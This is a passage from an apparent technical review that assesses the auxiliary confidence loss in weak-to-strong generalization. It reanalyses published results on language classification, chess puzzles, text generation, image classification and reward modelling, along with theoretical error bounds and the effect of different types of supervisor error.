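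Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, proved more generally that the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times a measure of how much the two disagree. A student therefore has to disagree with its supervisor to improve on it, but greater disagreement could make it either much better or much worse.

Yao and colleagues also show that the student beats the supervisor in cross-entropy exactly when it assigns the true answer a higher log-probability on average. This condition penalises confident mistakes more than a count of disputed items does. Raising the true answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.41 to its log-probability, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.01 subtracts 4.09, so one such mistake cancels ten such gains. A loss that pushes the student towards certainty can therefore raise its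 accuracy but worsen its cross-entropy.

### The entropy bound

Xu and colleagues come closest to a theoretical case for the confidence loss. They drop the requirements of a convex set and a reachable target, and derive a bound with the student's entropy in it:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − C + H + residual

All terms are averages over test items and training runs, and both errors are cross-entropies against the truth. H is the entropy of the student's predictions, which is low when those predictions are confident. C is the cross-entropy between the two models, with the student's probabilities as the target. If nothing else changes, a lower H tightens the bound, so confident predictions favour a gain. Xu and colleagues say the confidence loss is consistent with this because it encourages low entropy.

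However, the other terms do change. C − H is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of disagreement between the models, so making the student more confident changes both C and H. The residual is the distance from the student's probabilities to the truth, multiplied by the distance from the student's log-probabilities to the average log-probabilities of the supervisors that could have produced this student. Both distances are large if the student is confident and wrong.

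A single-item example shows how much this matters. The supervisor gives the true answer a probability of 0.6, so its cross-entropy is 0.51. For simplicity, this value is the same in every run.

| Student's probability of the true answer | Entropy H | Disagreement C − H | Residual | Student's cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
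| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 5.87 | 4.61 |

Moving from 0.8 to 0.99 and from 0.4 to 0.01 both reduce entropy to 0.06 and increase the disagreement. The first move shrinks the residual and improves the student, while the second makes the residual twelve times as large and the student's error five times as large. The bound holds in all four rows, but extra confidence helps only if the student is right, as with disputed items.

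Xu and colleagues also show that a large enough student is sure to beat its supervisor in one regression example. As the student grows, the residual vanishes, while the misfit shrinks but stays above zero. This guarantees a gain, but one that shrinks towards a minimum. In language models, by contrast, Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju found that they had more misfit. The regression example also has no confidence term, so it can't explain why adding one would help most at the widest gaps.

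## Does the benefit depend on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes?

The confidence loss reinforces the answers a student gives once alpha is high, so it can preserve correct answers only if the student hasn't yet learned its supervisor's mistakes. Some mistakes are much easier to learn than others. Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's errors with artificial ones and found that results varied widely depending on which labels were wrong, even when the number of wrong labels stayed the same. When the supervisor was trivially easy to copy, the loss had almost no benefit.

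### Why random errors are easier to escape

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment with linear probes on SciQ, a set of science questions. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. The activations came from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family. Each weak supervisor was a probe restricted to the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features, and the student was a probe with access to more of them. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the extra features a weight of zero.

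The supervisors trained on 10,000 items and labelled another 13,000. Their accuracy ranged from 57.6% with 10 features to 84.5% with 1,000. Students trained on their labels were hardly more accurate than the supervisors, and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. Other students trained on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. These students were substantially more accurate than their labels.

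Random and systematic errors differ in what a student learns by fitting the labels. Suppose a random 30% of the labels on yes/no questions are wrong. When the true answer is yes, the label is still yes 70% of the time, so the best prediction is 0.7, which rounds to the right answer. A student that fitted these labels as well as possible would be right every time, while agreeing with only 70% of them. But if the supervisor gets every chemistry question wrong, the student best predicts the labels on those questions by giving the wrong answer. More data averages out the random errors but teaches the systematic ones more thoroughly. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes the same problem in student-teacher training generally, where a student can inherit a biased teacher's errors even with abundant data.

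A 2025 post on the Alignment Forum compares learning from a supervisor that makes random mistakes to learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, so they learn roughly what a corrected edition would have taught.

Burns and colleagues also combined systematic and random errors by randomly flipping some labels from the 300-feature supervisor, which was 80.3% accurate. At the highest noise level, 10%, the labels would be about 74% accurate, but the student still reached roughly the supervisor's own accuracy because it removed the random errors while keeping the systematic ones.

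*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this. Its simplest student is a projection, which keeps only the part of the labels that the student's features can express. The student doesn't pick up supervisor errors that its features can't express, so two supervisors with equally large errors can produce very different students.

These probe results concern naive training. When the supervisor's errors are purely random, the confidence loss has little to correct. In the 30% example, an alpha of 0.5 would raise the average target for a true yes from 0.7 to 0.85 without changing the student's answer. The loss could still help when data is so scarce that the student starts to memorise individual wrong labels.

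### Six label sets with the same accuracy

To test the loss itself, Burns and colleagues went back to finetuning and compared ordinary weak labels with five artificial sets. They made each set by flipping true labels until it was exactly as accurate as the weak supervisor. Two of these sets relied on the ceiling model, the copy of the larger model trained on true labels.

| Label set | Which labels are wrong | What a student must learn to copy the errors |
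|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those the smaller model gets wrong | What a smaller model finds difficult |
| Random | A random selection | No rule exists, so it can only memorise |
| Longest prompts | Items with the most characters | To reverse its answer on long prompts |
| Shortest prompts | Items with the fewest characters | To reverse its answer on short prompts |
| Ceiling model unsure | Items on which the ceiling model is least confident | To reverse its least certain answers |
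| Ceiling model confidently correct | Items the ceiling model gets right with most confidence | To reverse its most certain answers |

The researchers trained students with and without the loss on three datasets (4, 6 and 12) and plotted PGR without giving the values. PGR varied "wildly" between label sets, and students trained on labels with random errors were among those that generalized well. The benefit of the confidence loss also depended critically on the type of error, though they concluded that the loss can help even when the errors are easy to imitate. Three datasets are too few to rank the types of error reliably, and two of them (6 and 12) belong to the group used for tuning.

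The last two rows show why label accuracy is a poor guide. The ceiling model is often wrong on the items it is unsure about, so a student that copies the supervisor's errors there loses little accuracy relative to the ceiling. The confidently correct set is much harder for the student. At 60% accuracy, the supervisor mislabels all of the 40% of items that the larger model finds easiest. A student could fit many of these labels early in training by reversing the answers it would otherwise be surest of, and the confidence loss would then reinforce the reversed answers.

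Burns and colleagues also tracked student-supervisor agreement over the two epochs of training, separately for items with right and wrong labels. When the errors were on the longest prompts, the student overfit much faster than with ordinary weak labels. When the errors were random, generalization often improved throughout training, because the student learned the task from the labels without learning the errors.

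The speed matters because alpha rises gradually during the warm-up. If a student has already learned to reverse its answers on long prompts before alpha becomes large, its hardened predictions match the wrong labels, and both parts of the target push it towards the mistake. If it still answers those prompts correctly at that point, the loss can preserve those answers.

The loss should therefore help most with errors that a student learns slowly. It makes little difference when the student would never learn the errors anyway, and it takes effect too late when the student learns them at once. Students seem to learn the errors of small language models slowly enough for the loss to help. This explanation fits the training curves, but testing it would take runs with different warm-up lengths for each type of error.

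### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues ended every prompt by stating the supervisor's answer, for example "I think this is correct", and then asking what the student thought. The student only had to repeat that answer to match its training labels.

| Average PGR | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | about 0.2 | about 0.8 |
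| Supervisor's answer in the prompt | 0.002 ± 0.003 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Under naive finetuning, the student did no better than its supervisor. It presumably retained the knowledge to answer many of the questions that the supervisor got wrong, but training had led it to repeat the supervisor's answers. The confidence loss raised average PGR by 0.044, compared with about 0.6 on the original tasks. With a supervisor at 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 90%, those are gains of 1.3 and 18 percentage points.

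Even this small gain could be due to chance. With the loss, the average PGR across the plot's nine tasks is 0.046 ± 0.108, and the caption doesn't define the ± figure. If 0.108 is the standard deviation across tasks, the standard error is a third of that, 0.036, and the average is only 1.3 standard errors above zero. If 0.108 is the standard error, the average is less than half a standard error above zero.

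Burns and colleagues nevertheless report that the loss beat naive finetuning and achieved "non-trivial generalization in several tasks". The two findings are compatible. For example, PGRs of 0.18 on three tasks, −0.12 on one and 0 on the other five would have an average of 0.047 and a standard deviation of 0.107, close to the published figures. So the loss can sometimes stop a student from copying an answer it can see, but not reliably enough to count on for a new task.

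Timing is again the likely reason. The student needs very little training to learn to repeat an answer from the prompt, so on most tasks its hardened predictions would match the supervisor's labels before alpha became large. The auxiliary loss would then have few disagreements left to preserve.

### Systematic errors in later studies

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study systematic or correlated label errors. The experiments below help show which errors are harmful, but they don't compare the confidence loss with naive finetuning under such errors, so the loss's effect remains largely untested.

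*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* used the loss in all 180 of its training runs. The runs paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the original language tasks. Before training each student, the researchers measured how much its answers agreed with the supervisor's beyond the agreement expected by chance from their accuracies. Students improved less on tasks where this excess agreement was greater, with a correlation of −0.85. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation fell to −0.35, or about 12% of the remaining variation. Similar errors therefore seem to matter, but much less than the raw correlation suggests. Since every student was trained with the loss, we can't tell from this study whether similar errors reduce the benefit of the loss or would reduce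 the gains from naive finetuning just as much.

This overlap also differs from the problem in the artificial experiments. A student may be able to predict a supervisor's mistake even though it would answer correctly on its own, and the loss can then help preserve the correct answer. If the student makes the same mistake, its own prediction supports the wrong label, and the loss reinforces the error from the start.

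Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors that rely on a misleading cue. In one image dataset, most waterbirds appear against water, so a supervisor may misjudge a waterbird photographed on land. When both the supervisor's training data and the student's contained few such exceptions, students still beat their supervisors. Their advantage shrank as the researchers raised the share of exceptions in the student's data but not the supervisor's, which presumably gave the student more labels that were wrong because of the cue.

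Liu and colleagues improved the results by using the student's confidence in a different way. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they kept only the items the student was most confident about and retrained the student on the supervisor's labels for those items. They also replaced cross-entropy with a generalized version that gives less weight to labels the student finds unlikely. Average accuracy was higher than with naive finetuning in 67 of 70 comparisons. Choosing items by confidence added 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of imbalance, and the generalized loss added 0.5 to 3.5. Burns and colleagues had tried the same generalized loss on their own tasks and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

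This result supports the confidence loss only indirectly. Liu and colleagues used the student's confidence to choose which labels to keep, whereas the confidence loss uses it to change the labels. When the supervisor was biased and the student's data was balanced, their selection tended to remove the exceptions from the training set. Some of the gain may therefore have come from dropping items with bad labels, which the confidence loss doesn't do.

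Systematic errors can harm a student more or less than random ones, depending on the task. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compared students trained on labels from BiomedCLIP, a medical image model, with students trained on randomly corrupted labels that had the same error rate. On tissue slides and skin lesions, the students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels had a ROC AUC 0.08 to 0.20 lower than the others. On chest X-rays with 15 classes, their ROC AUC was 0.027 to 0.044 higher. How easily a student can imitate the supervisor's errors is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't predict the result on every task.

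### Supervisors whose mistakes are predictable

Burns and colleagues expect superhuman models to imitate human supervisors more easily than the student models in their experiments imitated small models. If so, naive finetuning should do worse than it did in those experiments, and the confidence loss may have less time to work before the student learns the supervisor's errors. The rise in median PGR to nearly 80% would then probably overstate what to expect under human supervision.

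The experiment with the supervisor's answer in the prompt probably understates how much the loss would help with human supervisors. A real student would have to work out from the question what a person would answer, which is harder than repeating a visible label. Human errors also include careless, unpredictable slips, which a student can average out. How much the loss would help depends on the mix of slips and systematic mistakes, and on how quickly the student learned the systematic ones.

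Burns and colleagues found that adding random noise to ordinary weak labels made students imitate the supervisor less well, especially early in training, but didn't improve their final performance. The SciQ probes may explain this, because the student there removed the added noise but still learned the systematic errors beneath it.

A student's confidence may also track something other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets in which some other feature was more prominent to the model than whether a statement was true. They tested methods that train a model without labels or with labels only for easy items, and none performed reliably well. If what people would say is more prominent to a student than what is true, the confidence loss could reinforce human errors even where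 the training label is right.

Burns and colleagues proposed checking this more directly by having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. Training those models on the children's labels with and without the confidence loss would also show how much the loss helps when the mistakes are human.

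## Does it help on chess puzzles and other tasks with many possible answers?

Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training on chess puzzles as well as language classification, but they published no chess result for the confidence loss, so its effect there is unknown. The original loss is designed for yes-or-no answers, so researchers have to change it to use it on tasks with many possible answers. In one later study that adapted it to text generation, the average effect was close to zero.

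### Chess results under naive finetuning

The puzzles come from lichess.org, and the model has to write the first move of the solution. Burns and colleagues gave it a list of the moves played so far, and the label was a move such as "Qxc1+". They trained supervisors on 50,000 puzzles, had them label another 50,000 for the students, and tested on 5,000. Each weak label was the supervisor's single most likely move, with no probability attached. Training lasted five epochs, without early stopping.

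On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and larger students were hardly more accurate than smaller ones. PGR could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on language tasks it rose.

Some students even did worse than the same model with no finetuning. The models could already solve puzzles because they had seen many chess games in pretraining, and labels from a much weaker supervisor sometimes lowered their accuracy. PGR doesn't show this drop because it doesn't include the model's accuracy before finetuning. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) argue that a student should also have to beat a copy of itself that had no weak supervision, a stricter standard that some of the chess students would fail.

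On this evidence, chess looks like a good candidate for the confidence loss. Naive finetuning leaves most of the performance gap open when the supervisor is small, and a student that gets worse during training must have had correct answers earlier that were worth preserving. Accuracy on the puzzles before finetuning also rises with model size, unlike on the language datasets with inverse scaling, where the larger model was worse.

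### What the original study says about the loss on chess

Burns and colleagues say that bootstrapping, a different method, was their best on chess, and that none of their methods works consistently in all settings. EleutherAI later summarised the paper as finding the confidence loss effective on language tasks but not on chess. EleutherAI's own experiments covered only language datasets, so its claim about chess rests on its reading of the paper. That reading is plausible, because Burns and colleagues would presumably have named the confidence loss as their best chess method if it had beaten bootstrapping. But the loss could have helped less than bootstrapping, done nothing or done harm, or they may never have tested it on chess.

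Confidence thresholding keeps only the labels that the supervisor is most confident about, in these experiments the top 5% to 20% from each class. On both language and chess tasks, it helped only when the labels were very bad, for example 60% accurate, and stopped being useful at around 70% to 80% accuracy. Because the method relies on the supervisor's confidence, these results are little evidence of whether using the student's confidence would help.

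### Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes

In bootstrapping, a small model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for an even larger one. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models before the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off.

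Small steps help here because naive finetuning on chess has a much higher PGR when the gap between supervisor and student is small. Suppose the first supervisor scores 20%, and the next three models could reach 40%, 60% and 80% with true labels. If each step recovers 40% of the gap between the supervisor's score and what the student could reach, the students score 28%, 41% and 56%. The final student recovers about 61% of the gap between 20% and 80%. A single large step with a PGR of 5% would reach only 23%.

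In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks, where naive PGR doesn't fall as the gap widens, and no improvement on reward modelling.

*Trust Functions* repeated the chess task with open models and found a less consistent pattern. It measures recovery using the untrained model's score as the baseline, so the PGR values below were calculated from its accuracy figures.

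| Supervisor and its accuracy | Student | Naive finetuning | True labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9% | Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 36.3% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9% | Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 39.9% | 0.95 |
| OLMo2-1B, 28.5% | OLMo2-7B | 37.0% | 52.9% | 0.35 |
| OLMo2-1B, 28.5% | OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 54.5% | 0.38 |

Chess therefore does not always produce low PGR at wide gaps. The largest Qwen student came within two points of its ceiling without any special method, so the confidence loss would have had almost no room to improve it. The OLMo students had much more room to improve.

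Bootstrapping, which passed labels up through the Qwen models, gave modest gains in this study. It raised naive accuracy from 27.0% to 30.1% for the 4B student, from 33.7% to 34.2% for the 8B student, and from 38.1% to 39.1% for the 14B student. It added more when the researchers also filtered the labels with their trust function, raising the 14B student from 44.1% to 48.2%. The confidence loss isn't among the listed baselines, which differ only in the puzzles they select for training.

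### Why the loss doesn't carry over directly

The original loss balances the student's hardened predictions by setting a threshold at the batch median, but a threshold can't pick one move from the dozens that may be legal in a chess position. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues say that tasks with more than two classes should estimate the share of each class from the supervisor's predictions. That would work for three or four classes, but a batch of 32 puzzles contains at most 32 of the many possible moves. Knowing how often a move like "Qf5" occurs across puzzles also barely helps predict whether it is right in a given position.

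The obvious replacement is to use the student's most likely move as its hardened prediction. This removes the balancing, and without balancing, the other confidence penalties that Burns and colleagues tried gave negative results.

The chess labels cause another problem because they don't include probabilities. The mixed target gives the supervisor's move a weight of one minus alpha and the student's move a weight of alpha. The supervisor's move therefore gets more weight when alpha is below 0.5, and the student's when alpha is above 0.5, regardless of how confident either model was. The two moves tie at 0.5, the maximum alpha for most students in the language experiments. Soft labels avoid this problem because the student's answer can outweigh the supervisor's at a lower alpha when the supervisor is less confident.

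A language model also writes a move as a series of tokens, and in training it predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the label. Suppose the supervisor's move is Qf5, the student's top choice is Rxe8, and "Q" is a separate token. After "Q", the student's most likely continuation is some queen move, so a confidence term applied to each token would reinforce that queen move, even though its top choice was a rook move.

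Disagreements also mean something different when there are many answers. On a yes-or-no item, one of the two models must be right whenever they disagree. On a puzzle, both can be wrong, as in this invented set of 1,000:

| Outcome | Puzzles |
|---|---|
| Both right | 150 |
| Only the student right | 200 |
| Only the supervisor right | 50 |
| Both wrong, with different moves | 450 |
| Both wrong, with the same move | 150 |

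The student is right in only 200 of the 700 disagreements, or 29%. On a yes-or-no task, that would make its answers worse than the supervisor's, but here the supervisor is right in only 50. Suppose again that naive finetuning switches 60% of the disputed answers to the supervisor's and the confidence loss switches 20%. The student then solves 260 puzzles under naive finetuning and 320 with the loss. Keeping the student's answers helps whenever the student is more accurate than the supervisor, but the loss would also reinforce many wrong moves.

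Chess might also need a shorter warm-up. With five epochs of training, the original warm-up would last a full epoch, so the student would see every weak label once before the confidence loss reached full strength.

Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties by turning the puzzles into yes-or-no questions, as Burns and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions. The model would see a position and a candidate move, then judge whether the move is best. Half the candidate moves would be correct. The original loss could then be used unchanged, although judging a proposed move is easier than finding one.

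### The product confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also tried a loss that needs no threshold. It multiplies the supervisor's probability for each answer by the student's, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The result is the training target, which the student treats as fixed at each step. For example, with three possible answers:

| Answer | Supervisor | Student | Product | Target |
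|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The supervisor puts more probability on A, but the target favours B because the student puts far more probability on B and the supervisor puts some there too. The calculation uses one item at a time and works for any number of answers, so Burns and colleagues suggested that researchers might adapt it to generation.

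In preliminary experiments, this loss consistently beat naive finetuning on two language tasks but did poorly compared with the main confidence loss. A variant using the geometric mean (the square root of each product, rescaled) gave no gain. The paper reports no chess result for either version.

The arithmetic may explain why both were weaker. On a yes-or-no item, multiplying the probabilities adds the two models' log-odds. If the supervisor gives yes a probability above 0.5, the target is always higher than the student's current prediction, so this loss can slow the student's move towards the label but can't reverse it. If the supervisor puts yes at 0.7 and the student puts it at 0.2, the target is 0.37. The push towards yes is then 0.17, compared with 0.5 under naive finetuning. For a student at 0.01, the push shrinks to about 0.01. The main confidence loss, however, can push the student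 away from the label when alpha is high.

The geometric mean averages the student's and supervisor's log-odds instead of adding them. Its target equals the student's prediction only when the student matches the supervisor exactly, so with enough training the student learns to imitate the supervisor, as it does in naive finetuning.

The product loss would also have no effect with the original chess labels. Each label names one move and gives every other move a probability of zero, so the other products are zero and the target is just the supervisor's move. For the loss to have an effect, researchers would need the supervisor's probabilities for several moves.

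### Text generation

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the confidence loss on slot filling. In this task, the model reads a request to a home assistant, such as a request for a meeting reminder, and writes out the details it contains, such as the time. The researchers trained five supervisors of about 1 billion parameters each on 2,000 requests, then had them label another 2,000 for the student, Llama-2-7B. For the hardened prediction, they used the student's most likely word-piece at each position.

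The metric was a version of F1 that gives partial credit for near matches. The ceiling was 0.748, and the supervisors scored between 0.651 and 0.680. The table shows averages over three seeds.

| Supervisor | Without the confidence loss | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 0.687 | 0.673 | −0.014 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.660 | 0.696 | +0.036 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.702 | 0.691 | −0.011 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 0.690 | 0.684 | −0.006 |
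| TinyLlama | 0.667 | 0.658 | −0.009 |

The loss had no clear effect. It lowered the score for four of the five supervisors, but the average change was −0.001, and none of the five changes is larger than about one and a half standard errors. The one gain is especially doubtful because the OPT runs without the loss had a standard deviation of 0.059, many times that of most other runs.

The evidence of harm is somewhat better when several supervisors label the same requests and the student trains on all their labels. With three supervisors, the loss lowered the score from 0.711 to 0.694. With five, it lowered the score from 0.716 to 0.694, a drop of about 2.4 standard errors. Cui and colleagues conclude that the loss is not effective for such naive approaches but improves their Bayesian method, which estimates a distribution over the supervisors' labels. However, those improvements were only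 0.002 and 0.003, far smaller than the variation between seeds.

The loss raised average accuracy with all five supervisors on yes-or-no science questions in the same study. Generation may explain the difference, but the science questions also involved a different student model and a much wider gap between supervisor and ceiling.

The way Cui and colleagues built the labels may also have limited how much the confidence loss could help. The supervisor and student split words into different pieces, so the researchers converted the supervisor's probability for each word into probabilities for the student's pieces. They filled in the rest of each label from the student's own predictions, so the student already influenced its training labels without the confidence loss. In a test of their Bayesian method with five supervisors, labels without any of these probabilities gave a PGR of −0.15. Adding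 the supervisor's probabilities raised it to 0.45, and filling in the rest from the student raised it to 0.67.

### A stand-in for the loss on closed models

Somerstep and colleagues wanted to teach GPT-4o-mini to answer like a pirate, using answers from weaker models that had the right style but more factual errors. They couldn't add a custom loss because OpenAI doesn't release the model's weights. Instead, they doubled the training data, so that each question appeared once with the weak model's answer and once with GPT-4o-mini's own.

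GPT-4o then scored the trained model's answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. These are averages over four weak models:

| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data doubling | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Refined labels | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

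Data doubling preserved the content but taught little of the style, while bootstrapping did the reverse. For their own method, in the last row, the researchers put some of the weak answers in the strong model's prompt, had it write new answers in the same style, and trained on those.

They explain the trade-off with a regression model in which both the weak labels and the untrained student are biased. If m is the strength of the pull towards the untrained student, from 0 to 1, their result implies

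student's error ≥ (1 − m)² · (supervisor's bias)² + m² · (untrained student's bias)²

With both biases equal to 1, the right side is 1 at either extreme and 0.5 at m = 0.5. Mixing the two sources can therefore reduce the error below that of either one alone, but can't eliminate it. In the pirate task, the supervisor's bias is its factual mistakes and the untrained student's bias is its ordinary style.

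This is only indirect evidence about the confidence loss. The strong model's answers in the doubled data were generated before training, so they never take on the pirate style, whereas the hardened predictions in the real loss change as the student learns. Data doubling also has no warm-up, so the student's old answers count fully from the first step. Both differences make the new style harder to learn. The experiment does identify a risk for the real loss, because a student's existing answers can be factually right and still lack what the labels should teach.

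### Image classification

Image classifiers choose among many classes without generating text, so they can be used to study the number of possible answers separately from the problems of text generation. Burns and colleagues ran one such test on ImageNet, a photo dataset with 1,000 classes, using only naive training. The supervisor, AlexNet, was 56.6% accurate. A ResNet-50 student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. A stronger student, ViT-B/8, reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. As on chess, the stronger student recovered a smaller share of its gap, though it was more accurate.

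Two later papers use the confidence loss as a baseline for newer methods on images. *Vision Superalignment* compares the loss with a new version in which alpha varies by image. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests both versions with AlexNet supervising ViT-B/8, the same pair as in the original test, and also tries bootstrapping with ResNet-50 as the intermediate model.

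## Does it help when models learn to predict human preferences?

In the published tests that report figures for preference data, the confidence loss changes accuracy by less than a point on average, raising it on some datasets and lowering it on others. Later researchers ran all of these tests, using open models. Burns and colleagues published no result for the loss on this task.

In reward modelling, people compare two or more responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train an assistant to give responses that the reward model scores highly, so the assistant can learn the reward model's mistakes.

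### The ChatGPT reward-modelling result

Burns and colleagues used the proprietary comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Naive finetuning usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when student and supervisor were fairly close in compute. The researchers measured only the reward models' accuracy and didn't use the models to train an assistant.

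The best method added a round of language-model training before the student saw any weak labels. The student learned to predict the conversations and all the candidate responses, without being told which response people had preferred. The text included the responses that people ranked worst, so this step shouldn't have revealed the preferences. It raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. Some of that gain may come from the quality of the text, since humans or stronger models may have written the responses. When the researchers also used true labels to choose when to stop training, PGR reached about 30% to 40%.

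The paper gives no reward-modelling figure for the confidence loss, so its effect there is unknown, as it is on chess.

The stopping experiment gives a rough idea of how much the confidence loss could gain by preventing overfitting. Without the extra language-model training, stopping at the best moment typically added about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling, compared with about 15 on language classification. A method that only prevented the decline late in training would therefore raise PGR on reward modelling from about 10% to about 15%. The confidence loss might do better, because on language classification it also seems to raise the student's peak performance.

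### How the loss applies to a pair of responses

A reward model gives each response a score, and the difference between the scores determines the probability that people prefer response A to response B:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For example, scores of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B give a probability of 0.73 that A is the better response. Each pair is then a yes-or-no question, so the original loss applies unchanged. Hardening 0.73 to 1 pushes the two scores further apart.

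The balanced threshold can produce wrong hardened predictions on preference data, though, because these datasets usually store the chosen response before the rejected one. If the training code keeps that order, the true answer to every item is yes, but a threshold at the batch median still hardens half of the student's predictions to no, even if the student is perfect. Shuffling the order within each pair avoids this, as does a fixed threshold of 0.5. A study that reports a poor result for the loss on preference data should therefore specify how it ordered the pairs and set the threshold.

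### Harmlessness and helpfulness with GPT-2 and Qwen models

Xu and colleagues, whose entropy bound favours confident students, compared the confidence loss with naive finetuning on two preference datasets. CAI-Harmless comes from Anthropic's work on training harmless assistants with AI feedback. HH-RLHF contains human judgements, and the experiment used those about which response is more helpful. For each dataset, the supervisor trained on 4,000 pairs and then labelled another 4,000, on which the student trained for one epoch. The test set contained a further 4,000 pairs. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

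| Supervisor and student | CAI-Harmless, naive | With the loss | Change | HH-RLHF, naive | With the loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium | 93.05 | 92.81 | −0.24 | 66.15 | 66.21 | +0.06 |
| GPT-2, GPT-2 Large | 93.88 | 94.51 | +0.63 | 67.69 | 67.73 | +0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large | 95.47 | 95.40 | −0.07 | 67.93 | 68.08 | +0.15 |
| Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-7B | 96.45 | 96.40 | −0.05 | 68.45 | 68.80 | +0.35 |
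| Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | 96.03 | 95.65 | −0.38 | 66.03 | 67.73 | +1.70 |
| Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B | 96.48 | 96.13 | −0.35 | 67.90 | 69.20 | +1.30 |

On CAI-Harmless, students trained with the loss scored lower in five of six model pairs, for an average change of −0.08 points. On HH-RLHF, they scored higher in all six, for an average gain of 0.60 points, most of it from the two pairs with a Qwen-14B student. Many of the differences are tiny. A change of 0.04 points is fewer than two test pairs out of 4,000, and the largest drop on CAI-Harmless is about 15 test pairs.

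The comparison favours the loss because its figures are the best of six settings, while those for naive finetuning were not selected this way. The settings combined two maximum weights, 0.5 and 0.75, with warm-ups over 20%, 50% or 100% of training. On CAI-Harmless, even the best setting usually fell short of naive finetuning, which is fairly convincing evidence that the loss doesn't help there. The small gains on HH-RLHF are less convincing, because picking the best of six could alone produce gains of that size.

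The gains of 1.70 and 1.30 points deserve more attention, but they start from oddly low naive results. With the same 1.8B supervisor, the naive 14B student scored 2.4 points below the naive 7B student. The loss recovered 1.7 of those points, and the 14B student still scored below the 7B student. Perhaps the larger student had overfitted to the weak labels and the loss prevented some of that, as intended. The naive runs may also have been unlucky. It's hard to tell, because Xu and colleagues ran at least three seeds but report no spread for these accuracies.

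Another loss in the same experiment suggests that the gains on HH-RLHF may have little to do with the student standing by its own answers. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the prediction and the target:

RCE = −[f · log f_w + (1 − f) · log(1 − f_w)]

For a given weak label f_w, this expression is linear in the student's prediction f, so it is lowest at f = 1 when the supervisor favours yes and at f = 0 when the supervisor favours no. Reverse cross-entropy therefore makes the student certain of the supervisor's answer, whereas the confidence loss makes it more certain of its own. Yet on HH-RLHF, reverse cross-entropy also beat naive finetuning in all six pairs, by about 0.7 points on average, and its largest gains were with the same two 14B students. Either certainty helps on this dataset no matter whose answer the student adopts, or the naive scores for those students are low by chance. Neither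 explanation does much to support the idea that the student is correcting its supervisor's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues got better results by using reverse cross-entropy only on the items where the supervisor was least certain and ordinary cross-entropy on the rest. This combination beat the confidence loss in 11 of the 12 comparisons in the table, though they chose its best result from several settings.

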